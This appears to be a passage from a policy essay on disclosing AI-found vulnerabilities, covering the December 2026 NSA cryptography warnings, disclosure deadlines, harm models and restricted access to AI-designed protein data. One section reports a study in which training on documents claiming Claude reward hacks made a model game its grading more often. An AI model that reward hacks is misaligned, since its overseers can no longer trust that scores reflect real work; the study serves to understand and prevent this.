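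That advantage probably matters less than the type of flaw, because an attacker can test a suspected flaw on his own copy of the software. The flaw was a common one, in code that anyone can download, so each check was quick. One maintainer's success with it doesn't show how often agents would succeed with a rarer flaw, or with a weakness in a bank's procedures, which they can't download and search.

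Willison concluded that open-source projects need new ways of handling security flaws, since they usually keep flaws secret until a fix is ready. He also quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 reports of security flaws in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month this summer. About three quarters contained something worth investigating. This suggests that AI tools often find flaws without any hint. If so, a hint helps an attacker less than Madhavapeddy's experience implies.

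### The December 2026 cryptography warnings

Cryptography has far fewer places to look than software does, but each takes much longer to check. Websites, banks and messaging apps rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, the oldest common method, relies on large numbers being hard to factor. Elliptic-curve cryptography is newer and uses shorter keys, often of 256 or 384 bits. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so in 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, released *post-quantum* algorithms to replace them.

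On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets rules for classified American systems, told the operators of those systems to move to post-quantum algorithms immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but it didn't name the algorithms. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that three government bodies, including the NSA, said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the call to move quickly.

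Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum algorithms themselves. Outside cryptographers considered the attack impractical, and many people confused it with the other discovery, which was separate.

### How outside experts read the NSA's advice

The same day, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code for the programming language Go, inferred the weakness from the recommended defences (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). He noticed that the NSA had told operators to look out for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, whose keys are 384 and 521 bits long. Those other curves include the 256-bit ones that protect much of the internet. The NSA hadn't flagged RSA, and it accepted RSA or P-384 as a stopgap for systems that couldn't yet switch to post-quantum algorithms. Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves were "likely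 broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

He drew on other clues too, though most of them have a plausible alternative explanation.

| Clue | What Valsorda inferred | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA flagged the smaller curves | They are weak | Its approved list already left them out |
| AI companies made the discovery, and the agencies mentioned no advance in quantum computers | The attack runs on ordinary computers | AI can find quantum attacks too, as Anthropic's did that week |
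| The NSA allowed a combination of old and new algorithms that it used to discourage | It is in a great hurry | The combination is the easiest one to obtain |
| The threat is not "immediate and widespread" | An attack may exist but cost too much for most attackers | The agencies wanted to calm the public |

Hurst (2026) made the main objection in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. The NSA already recommended P-384 and RSA keys of 3,072 bits or more, so he would have expected the same list with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026) added in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so an algorithm it leaves out isn't necessarily insecure.

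The value of the list as a clue depends on how likely the NSA was to publish it anyway. Suppose a reader puts the chance that the 256-bit curves are weak at 30%, and is sure the NSA would flag them if they were. If there was a 90% chance of the NSA flagging them without a new attack, seeing the list should raise the reader's estimate only to 32%. If that chance was 20%, the estimate should rise to 68%. Hurst's point about the earlier guidance suggests the smaller increase, although the NSA's sudden urgency is separate evidence that the curves are weak.

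Several other experts agreed with Valsorda, but not independently. Security researcher Steve Bellovin also concluded, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), that some elliptic curves were no longer strong enough. He took the NSA's acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring. But he relied on Valsorda's analysis of the advice and admitted that outsiders didn't know what the risk was. Security specialist Bruce Schneier later wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was broken. Cryptographers sometimes call an algorithm broken when an attack is faster than expected but still needs far too much computation to be practical.

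In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Andy Wang (2026) took the reasoning much further. He noted that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015, and asked how the agency could be confident that a brand-new attack wouldn't soon reach 384-bit curves too. He suspects the NSA had known about the weakness for years. This is speculation. The NSA said in 2015 that it was worried about quantum computers, and it might accept P-384 simply because operators need something to use in the meantime.

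Other readers guessed differently. orthonormal (2026), in *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP*, thought the warning might mean that AI had found an efficient way, at least in theory, to factor large numbers, which would threaten RSA. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that he had been briefed and that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, reports that Prince then softened this, advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

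### The joint statement and the labs' reasons for secrecy

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the centre's technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, also saw no immediate threat.

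On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that by 6 December neither the companies nor the government had said whether the findings weakened the affected algorithms or broke them completely.

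The companies didn't explain why they left the algorithms unnamed. They said they look for such weaknesses before releasing a model because early discovery gives defenders time to act, and that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards so that their models wouldn't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Withholding the dates would serve the same purpose, because a rival who knew how long the search took could better estimate the effort needed to repeat it.

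Even their reassurances helped readers narrow down what had been left out. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, which rules out faulty software. They also said the post-quantum standards were unaffected, which leaves the older algorithms. People needed to know that the replacements were safe, so telling them was probably justified despite what it revealed. But a publisher that denies only some guesses will eventually confirm the right one by not denying it, so it should decide before publication which questions it will answer.

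Secrecy may not last long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, relays press reports that the government asked the leading laboratories to stop this research, partly for fear that China would steal it. One critic he quotes expects Chinese models to make the same discoveries within six to nine months. Mowshowitz thinks it will take closer to a year and supports letting the government decide.

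### Objections to the vague warning

Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, objected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the vagueness hurt the people it was supposed to protect. He understood that the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. Everyone else had to rely on fragments of information that might be wrong. He feared that panic would push organisations to replace their cryptography without enough planning or testing, which costs more and can take important systems offline.

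He also argued that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in any decision to keep such a weakness secret. In his view, the government's existing process for deciding whether to reveal flaws tends towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

Johnson describes online fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable, and Caputo and colleagues report that the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. Some of this would have happened anyway. Bitcoin uses a 256-bit curve, so its owners might have sold even faster if the NSA had announced that such curves were weak. But an organisation that relied on RSA would at least have known whether it had time to plan.

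If Valsorda is right, withholding the name protected very little, because a specialist worked it out on the first day. The NSA may have meant specialists to work it out. The method is much better protected, since none of these readings comes close to revealing it. An attacker who correctly guesses which curves are weak must still discover how to attack them, and that discovery took unreleased models from two leading laboratories.

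Hurst's objection also suggests how to write advice that reveals less. The NSA's list was ambiguous because it largely repeated earlier guidance. Recommending a move to post-quantum algorithms doesn't by itself show whether RSA or elliptic curves are affected, since the move deals with a weakness in either. The stopgaps were more revealing, but operators who couldn't move at once needed them. In the voice-cloning case, a firm that wanted to hide which telephone check had failed could advise banks to call customers back on a known number, since this also protects against stolen passwords and guessed answers to security questions.

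### When published threats become training data

AI developers train models on large amounts of public text, so a published description of a threat may affect how a later model behaves. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a loophole in the grading instead of doing the task properly.

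Researchers trained models of five sizes on invented documents claiming that Claude often reward hacks. The documents contained general claims and no instructions. In the largest model, the training roughly doubled the original rate of reward hacking. Documents claiming that Claude never reward hacks had the opposite effect.

The documents totaled 150 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), or about 112 million words. That is as much text as 5,600 reports of 20,000 words each, all making the same point. Most of the change appeared within the first 59 million tokens, which is still about 2,200 such reports. Ordinary later training, which teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, removed the increase.

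A single misuse forecast is therefore unlikely to change a model's behaviour in this way. The experiment was also about what a model does of its own accord, while misuse forecasts are mostly about what people ask it to do. The more obvious risk with these forecasts is that a later model learns a published method and repeats it to someone who gets past its safeguards. Removing instructions from the public version reduces that risk as well.

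### A reconstruction test before publication

Flores and colleagues recommend testing how someone could exploit a description with an AI model. A publisher can adapt this test to check whether readers can work out omitted details, by giving the draft to an expert and an AI model that haven't seen the private findings and recording what they recover. Valsorda reached his conclusion in less than a day, so the NSA could have learned before publication what a specialist would infer from its advice.

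The test could run as follows:

1. List each withheld detail and how much harm it could do, before anyone sees the draft.
2. Ask one expert and one model to guess those details from public sources alone.
3. Give the draft to a different expert and a fresh session of the same model, along with any related advice already in print. Ask for their best guesses, how confident they are and which sentences led them there.
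4. Compare the two sets of guesses, and record how long each correct one took.
5. Rewrite the sentences that gave a detail away, and repeat the test with people who haven't seen the earlier draft.

Comparing readers' guesses with guesses made from public sources alone shows how much the draft adds. Without that comparison, a publisher might cut a useful sentence to hide something any expert would have guessed. Suppose the security firm plans to publish its overall pass rate and which type of defence was weak, but not which banks did worst or how it cloned the voices.

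| Withheld detail | Recovered without the draft | Recovered with the draft | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small banks did worse than large ones | By both | By both | Leave the draft alone, since readers will guess this anyway |
| Which cloning software worked | By neither | By the model, from a remark about its price | Cut the remark |
| Which banks missed every call | By neither | By neither | Keep the names out |

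The model should be at least as capable as the ones attackers can get. If it refuses to help, the firm has learned only about that model's safeguards, as Madhavapeddy found when he switched from Claude to DeepSeek. Running an open-weight model on the firm's own computers would also keep the draft out of another company's logs.

Wrong guesses are worth recording too. If the expert confidently concludes that the weakness is in a bank's mobile app, customers may do the same and stop using a safe app. A sentence saying the app is not affected might prevent this without helping a fraudster much.

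A tester's failure to work out an omitted detail is weaker evidence than a success. Suppose 5% of capable readers could work it out. A single expert would miss it 95% of the time, and a group of ten would all miss it about 60% of the time. But if 100 such readers saw the published version, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one would work it out, and that reader could tell the rest. For a detail that could do serious harm, the firm should use several testers and assume that a determined reader will do better than they did.

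## Deciding when to publish

The firm that tested banks' voice checks could tell the banks first and the public later. The delay helps only if somebody can build a defence in the meantime, everyone who knows keeps the secret, and attackers are unlikely to find the weakness themselves before the defence is ready.

### Harm when publication waits for the defences

In the earlier harm model, the firm published at once, so the extra attempts began long before the banks had changed their checks. Suppose it tells the banks privately instead and publishes only when their defences are ready. Attempts then stay at their current rate for the L months of lag, and rise by the share *a* only once defences have cut the success rate by the share *d*. Over T months the harm is:

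L + (T − L) × (1 + a) × (1 − d)

With the same inputs as before (25% more attempts, a 40% lower success rate, an 18-month lag and a two-year period), the total with the delay is 18 + 6 × 1.25 × 0.6, or 22.5 units, compared with 27 for immediate publication and 24 for silence. The delay always saves *a* × L units over immediate publication, here 4.5, because it prevents the extra attempts during the months when they would succeed most often.

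This assumes that a private notice works as well as publicity. If the notice cut the success rate by only 20%, the total would be 24 units, no better than silence. That could easily happen, since the firm may not know every exposed bank, and a bank can ignore a private letter without its customers finding out.

If private notice worked as well as publishing, the firm would do better by never publishing, which would lower the total to 21.6 units. The case for publishing after the wait therefore depends on the banks that a private notice misses or fails to persuade.

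### How rediscovery changes the calculation

If the chance that someone else finds the weakness is the same every month, the chance that it is still secret falls by the same proportion each month.

| Chance of rediscovery each month | Still secret after 3 months | Still secret after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 70% |
| 20% | 51% | 2% |

Suppose gangs that find the voice-cloning method make the same 25% more attempts, starting in the month they find it. The expected harm over two years, again with an 18-month lag, is then:

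| Chance of rediscovery each month | Silence | Immediate publication | Private notice, then publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 27 | 22.5 |
| 2% | 25.3 | 27 | 23.3 |
| 20% | 29.0 | 27 | 26.0 |

In this example, waiting never does worse than immediate publication, because a gang that finds the method in the first month does no more damage than publication would have done. But when the chance of rediscovery is 20% a month, the advantage of waiting is only one unit, and it disappears if publicity would have the banks ready two months sooner. At 2% a month, publicity would have to save about seven and a half months to cancel the advantage. This is the best argument for shortening deadlines as rediscovery becomes more common, because secrecy then gains so little that a small increase in defenders' speed outweighs it.

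### Rediscovery before and after AI

Older estimates for software are mostly low. According to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*, RAND estimated that other people find about 6% of secret flaws within a year, or roughly 0.5% a month. Sophos quotes another RAND result, that a quarter of secret flaws don't survive 18 months, which is about 1.6% a month.

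*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that different people had reported the same flaw in 12.7% of cases. The share ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. These figures are totals over several years, not monthly rates.

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came in the first month after the original report. A constant monthly rate therefore understates the early risk and overstates the later risk. For Chrome, about 6.5 of the 10.8 percentage points would fall in the first month. Rediscoveries may have declined later partly because vendors had fixed the flaws, so nobody could find them any more. The count also includes only people who reported what they found, and a publisher is more worried about people who didn't.

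AI has weakened the case for keeping flaws secret in widely used open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now says to treat flaws found with AI help as public, because several researchers tend to find them at the same time, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May 2026 that these bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. He complained that maintainers spent their time sorting duplicates because researchers couldn't see one another's reports on the private list.

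Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes a colleague who was "sorely tempted" to stop keeping AI-found flaws secret at all, and points to similar views among maintainers of internet name servers. The security company VulnCheck noticed that several flaws in Anthropic's records seemed to have been patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, in the encryption library OpenSSL, another group had already found the flaw and supplied a fix.

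Maintainers notice duplicates more than they notice flaws that only one person has found, and Linux attracts an unusual number of searchers. A controlled test gave lower figures. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six known flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic uses to search for flaws. Each model had three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, finding 3 of the 6 flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, and Kimi K2 never did. But GPT-5.5's attempts cost $61 in total, or about $12 per success, so an attacker could afford to keep trying. The models tested date from last spring, and today's would probably do better.

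None of these rates applies directly to a misuse route such as voice cloning, which a gang can discover by making a phone call. A publisher could get a rough figure by having two red teams search separately. If the first team finds 20 weaknesses and the second finds 10 of those 20, a capable searcher has roughly an even chance of finding any given weakness in the time the second team had. The estimate will be too high if the teams share tools and habits that attackers lack.

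### The deadlines announced in November 2026

Two organisations that report many software flaws have decided to wait less time before publishing them. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, announced its change on 13 November, and Anthropic followed three days later.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous limit | 90 days to fix, plus 30 for users to install the patch | 90 days |
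| New limit | 90 days in total now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports made from 1 January 2027 |
| Extra wait after a patch | None | 30 days before full technical details, down from 45 |
| Flaws already used in attacks | 7 days | 7 days |

Both give rediscovery as a reason. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old rules assumed people wrote fixes at human speed and rarely found the same flaw independently. The company reports, without giving a rate, that rediscovery is rising, and it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days.

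Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, adds two reasons for Project Zero's disclosure policy. Attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so holding back the explanation for another 30 days mainly creates "a false sense of secrecy". The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can't keep negotiating over each one.

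Anthropic still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing a full explanation, but it and Project Zero disagree about how useful that is. Attackers probed an OCaml maintainer's website within ten minutes of seeing his proposed fix, which supports Project Zero's view, at least for open-source code. A full explanation might still help attackers who lack the skill or tools to study a patch, but that group is shrinking, so Anthropic's wait will probably protect fewer users each year.

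They also disagree about whether severity should change the deadline. Anthropic gives serious flaws less time, while Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline because severity affects how much damage an attack does, not how likely attackers are to discover the flaw. Under the harm model, a flaw that is ten times as damaging does ten times the harm whether the publisher waits or not, so the best date stays the same, which supports Project Zero's policy. A shorter deadline for serious flaws makes sense only if it gets vendors to fix those flaws first.

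### Objections and exceptions

Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They worried mainly that an immediate cut to the deadline would give attackers the details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their systems. They also expected a strict deadline to push Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe ones from elsewhere. And a vendor that couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in stages over about a year.

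Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows other exceptions if publication would probably cause harm on a huge scale and a delay could prevent it. The team has granted five in 12 years, including for Spectre and Meltdown. These were flaws in computer processors, which companies can't replace by sending out an update. The team will also publish earlier if the vendor asks or if someone else has already released the details.

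Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is more flexible. It offers an extra 14 days to a maintainer who is making progress. The company will agree a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws in the written standards that many programs follow. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

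Anthropic's new disclosure deadlines don't cover flaws that AI has found but no person has checked. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic didn't say which deadline applies to those flaws.

### Whether vendors can work that fast

*SoK* (2026), a review of how AI has changed the search for flaws, suggests that many vendors would need to work much faster to meet shorter deadlines. It examined 1,417 cases from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. Among flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. At least half of those fixes would have missed a 90-day deadline, and far more would have missed a 30-day one.

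The median is close to 120 days, perhaps because vendors work to whatever deadline they get. If so, a shorter deadline could bring earlier fixes. Chrome's developers have shown that faster repair is possible. They took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that credited an AI system with the discovery, the median was 16 to 26 days. But Google funds Chrome, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

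*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May 2026 the company had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of flaws without one tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

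Some of these reports were only days old, and 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms. The 12% figure therefore underestimates the share of real flaws that maintainers fix in time. But some maintainers have clearly fallen behind. Anthropic is holding serious reports that have already passed its 90-day limit, and it has given those maintainers another 30 days.

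The consequences of missing a deadline also depend on how often and how soon attackers respond. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws found with AI help in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used only 14 of them, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. Among flaws that attackers used, the median time from publication to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers had used about 23% of those flaws on or before the day of publication, so waiting longer to publish would have hidden attacks already under way.

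*SoK* did not find that the time from publication to attack had noticeably shortened, which contradicts VulnCheck's figure. Whichever is right, the typical attack doesn't come within minutes of a patch. Silvanovich assumes that it does, which is a cautious basis for policy, and calls the assumption "reasonable, though imperfect".

### Choosing between a fixed date and a working defence

Project Zero publishes on a fixed date whether or not a patch exists. The alternative is to publish when a defence works. The Linux kernel's security team comes close to this. It sets no limit on the time needed to write a fix, and once the fix is finished, it lets people delay the release by seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. A related mailing list for companies that distribute Linux counts its deadline from the first message, so the kernel team tells researchers not to contact that list until a fix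 is ready. Otherwise, they might have to publish without one.

A fixed publication date can be better than waiting for banks to change their checks, even if it comes before they are ready. Suppose the banks would take six months if publication waited for them. With the earlier inputs, harm over two years would be 19.5 units. If the firm published after three months and the banks still took six, harm would rise to 20.25 units. But if the deadline made the banks finish in four months, harm would fall to 19.25 units. In this example, the fixed date reduces harm if it makes the banks finish more than a month and a half sooner.

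That depends on whether the banks believe the firm will publish. Anthropic let serious reports run past its old limit, which gives maintainers some reason to doubt the new one. Project Zero has made only five exceptions in 12 years, so its threat to publish is much more convincing.

Waiting for a defence creates a different problem, since somebody has to decide when the defence works. Project Zero and a vendor often exchanged several messages before they agreed on whether a flaw was fixed, and partly for this reason Project Zero dropped that question from its policy. The voice-cloning firm could avoid much of the argument by choosing a test in advance. For example, it might publish once no more than 5 of 50 new calls get through, or after 12 weeks, whichever comes first. A bank that needed more time could ask for one short extension, as maintainers can under Anthropic's policy.

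The firm could also publish a *hash* of its finding, as Anthropic does for each flaw, to prove later that it hadn't changed the finding during the wait. A hash is a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can realistically work back from it to a long description, but once the details are public, anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches. If the finding were one of ten banks' names, a gang could hash all ten and see which matched, so the firm would need to add some random text before computing the hash. The hash proves only that the finding existed by the time the hash became public. Anthropic warns that the dates in its list come from its own records and can be earlier than the date of publication.

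### Weaknesses that have no patch

When a misuse route exploits people or biology, there may be no equivalent of a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe mention HIV, which still has no vaccine, and oil facilities, which drones can approach from too many directions for defenders to simply block their path. They also doubt the common suggestion that researchers should warn society about fake text, because checking everything one reads takes effort and may lead people to distrust true reports too.

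Detection software is a less reliable defence than it looks. Researchers testing Grover, a 2019 program that wrote fake news articles, used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognise. The remaining articles were harder to catch until the researchers trained the detector on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering, so a publisher shouldn't assume that a defence is ready once a detector is released.

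A better substitute is usually to change a procedure that the attack has to get past. The publisher can then wait for evidence that people are following the changed procedure before publishing.

| Weakness | What could replace a patch | Sign that it is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Staff trust a familiar voice | A callback before any large payment | Few test calls succeed, including urgent ones from a fake boss |
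| A pathogen has no vaccine | Screening of orders for genetic material, and a quick diagnostic test | Nearly all suppliers reject test orders, and hospitals have the test |
| Drones can reach a chemical tank | Smaller stocks or a less dangerous chemical | Inspectors confirm the change |

Defenders can sometimes switch off the exposed service while they work on a lasting fix. Silvanovich notes that vendors have begun to temporarily disable parts of a program for this reason. A bank could suspend voice checks for large transfers the same day, though this would slow its service.

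If no defence is possible, waiting only postpones the harm. With *d* at zero and an 18-month wait, the model gives 25.5 units, compared with 24 for silence. A longer wait brings the total closer to 24 but never below it. In this case, the publisher should set a date to review the decision instead of a date to publish, and release the finding only if a defence has become possible or attackers have clearly learned of the weakness. This calculation leaves out other reasons to publish, such as the public's right to know about a risk it faces.

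### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI borrowed the idea of delay from software security. It withheld the trained weights (the files needed to run the model) for the larger versions of GPT-2, then released them in order of size over the following months, ending with the largest in November. It called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

The plan met few of the conditions for a useful delay. No vendor could patch people's tendency to believe fluent text, and skilled readers could learn roughly how to build another model from OpenAI's description. Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version. They wanted to show that a malicious person could do the same, and that partial publication was therefore pointless. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month,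 while OpenAI waited several.

The students who copied GPT-2 showed that secrecy would not stop capable people from reproducing the model, but not that a fraudster with no training could have done the same. They copied it partly because OpenAI had withheld it, which shows that announcing a secret can speed up rediscovery. A publisher that announces a delay should therefore expect faster rediscovery than one that tells defenders quietly.

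Other researchers drew different lessons. Grover's developers published its code at once but at first gave the larger models' weights only to researchers who emailed them, and released them to everyone several months later. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI, saying such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he argued that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. A publisher who favours openness whether or not they think a model is dangerous should probably say what evidence would persuade them to wait.

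Nobody can say how much fake text the delay prevented, because OpenAI released no comparable model immediately. A similar delay would achieve almost nothing today, when anyone can download far better text generators. The findings behind December's cryptography warnings are better suited to delay, because making them required unreleased models and because the replacement algorithms already exist.

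## Deciding who sees the full version

Some details of a finding stay dangerous long after defenders have acted on the rest. The firm that tested banks' voice checks still has its recordings, software settings and call scripts. Researchers would need these to repeat the test, and a fraudster could use them the same day. If the firm chooses restricted release, it has to decide who gets this material, stop them passing it on and judge when to share it more widely.

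### The IBBIS tiers for AI-designed proteins

Biology has a well-documented example. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order could produce a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins in ways this software often missed. The team, which included researchers from Microsoft and DNA companies, helped improve the software first. It told the industry in about July 2024 and released a public draft that December.

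When the team submitted its paper to *Science*, it left out some sensitive details and explained why. The journal's reviewers asked for them anyway. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise, in which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and code and gives them to researchers it approves. As far as Microsoft knows, no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

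Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and one of the paper's authors, explained the three tiers in a Microsoft Research podcast.

| What the tier contains | What it would save someone who meant harm |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | Generating them with public tools |
| The sequences, with a note of whether the software flagged each one | Also finding out which ones the software misses |
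| The code for the whole process | Building it from scratch |

The second tier adds only test results, yet the team judged it more sensitive than the sequences alone. An attacker could use the results to choose which candidates to try, just as a gang could use the voice-cloning firm's results for each bank to decide whom to call.

The authors sorted the material by asking how much easier each item would make an attack for someone who already had the public tools. This let them publish more than they had first intended, including a lot of information that the December 2024 draft left out. Even the draft had enough data to persuade some scientists who, according to Alexanian, had found earlier warnings about AI and biology less convincing.

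Bruce Wittmann, the lead author, said that the major screening systems had a fix for the original problem within a week or two, and that the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then spent between a year and a half and two years working out what to publish and how. Because DNA companies already had the fix, the delay mostly affected scientists who wanted to check the work. A publisher with less money than Microsoft might have given up and published either everything or nothing. Future publishers can at least copy the procedure, which Alexanian said IBBIS was already discussing with other groups.

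### Who gets in and who decides

Applicants to IBBIS give their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. Alexanian wants most people to get access. Applicants need a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives anyone it turns down its reasons, which they can dispute.

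Under the rules for *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether AI models give dangerous biomedical help, applicants also have to say how they will store the data. The rules let the researchers hand over only the minimum a project needs, which is sensible because someone testing a new screening program may need the sequences but not the code that produced them.

A committee can check an applicant's identity far more easily than his intentions. *BioTIER* (2026), another biological test for AI models, lists the difficulty of checking intentions among the obstacles to giving verified scientists more access, along with shared passwords, faked identities and uneven supervision. A dishonest scientist at a respected university would probably be approved. His affiliation is a safeguard mainly because the university can discipline him later, and that won't deter him if he expects to have left by then.

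Leaving the decision to IBBIS prevents the authors from refusing a critic who wants to prove them wrong. However, IBBIS isn't entirely separate from them, because Alexanian is one of the authors and Microsoft paid for the programme. Microsoft paid with an endowment, which gives it less influence over later decisions than a yearly grant would.

Both of Microsoft's accounts date from the launch in October 2025 and give no figures for requests or approvals. IBBIS could publish those figures without helping an attacker. If it rejected 40 of its first 100 applicants, and most of those 40 worked at small institutions, outsiders could reasonably suspect that the rules were too strict.

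The arrangement also allows another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes, and IBBIS to declassify material when the risk subsides, though Microsoft doesn't specify how far the risk must fall. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, another co-author, suggested repeating the study every six months because the AI tools it used were already two years old. Repeat studies could also help decide when to widen access. Once anyone can generate similar sequences in an afternoon, hiding the originals achieves little, but the list of sequences that still get past the software should stay restricted until somebody fixes the software.

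### Leaks and how to trace them

Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Suppose every approved reader has a 1% chance of leaking the material in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in that year is about 10% with 10 readers, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. A publisher that shares a finding with a whole industry should therefore expect it to become public and prepare defences before it does.

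A publisher can trace a leak by giving each reader a slightly different copy. If ten sentences each have two possible wordings, the publisher can make 1,024 distinct versions. But a leaker can ask an AI model to reword the document, or share a short conclusion such as "small banks do worst" over the phone. Tracing is therefore better at protecting recordings, code and data than a ranking.

It is safer to let people use files without giving them a copy. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where approved users run their own programs on the data. Results can leave only after someone has checked them, and for sensitive data the system can keep logs and look for unusual activity. The reading rooms for American chemical plants applied a similar idea to paper documents. The voice-cloning firm could let a researcher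 test a new detector on its recordings and take away only the detection rate.

People who hold restricted information also become targets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had two security incidents in 2026. In March attackers stole a key for public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. It has since gained much deeper access to AI companies' secrets, which makes it a more attractive target.

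### Defenders outside the group

The protein researchers warned DNA companies through an industry consortium, which now has more than 40 members in 10 countries. A company outside the consortium may have had to wait until its software supplier passed on the fix or the public draft came out. The voice-cloning firm would have the same problem if it warned banks through a trade association that the smallest banks hadn't joined.

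Affiliation rules tend to favour rich countries, because a committee can verify a well-known university in minutes but may never have heard of a provincial laboratory in a poor country. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which drew on interviews with more than 20 experts, proposes two main principles, setting access according to a tool's risk and balancing security with equitable access. Achieving that balance takes money and staff. A publisher could, for example, pay a regional health body to vouch for local applicants.

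Restricting who sees the full version does less harm when the fix can be shared without the finding. A DNA company, for example, can install better screening software without seeing any of the redesigned proteins. The restriction mainly hurts people who want to check the finding or build their own defence, such as a new company writing rival screening software.

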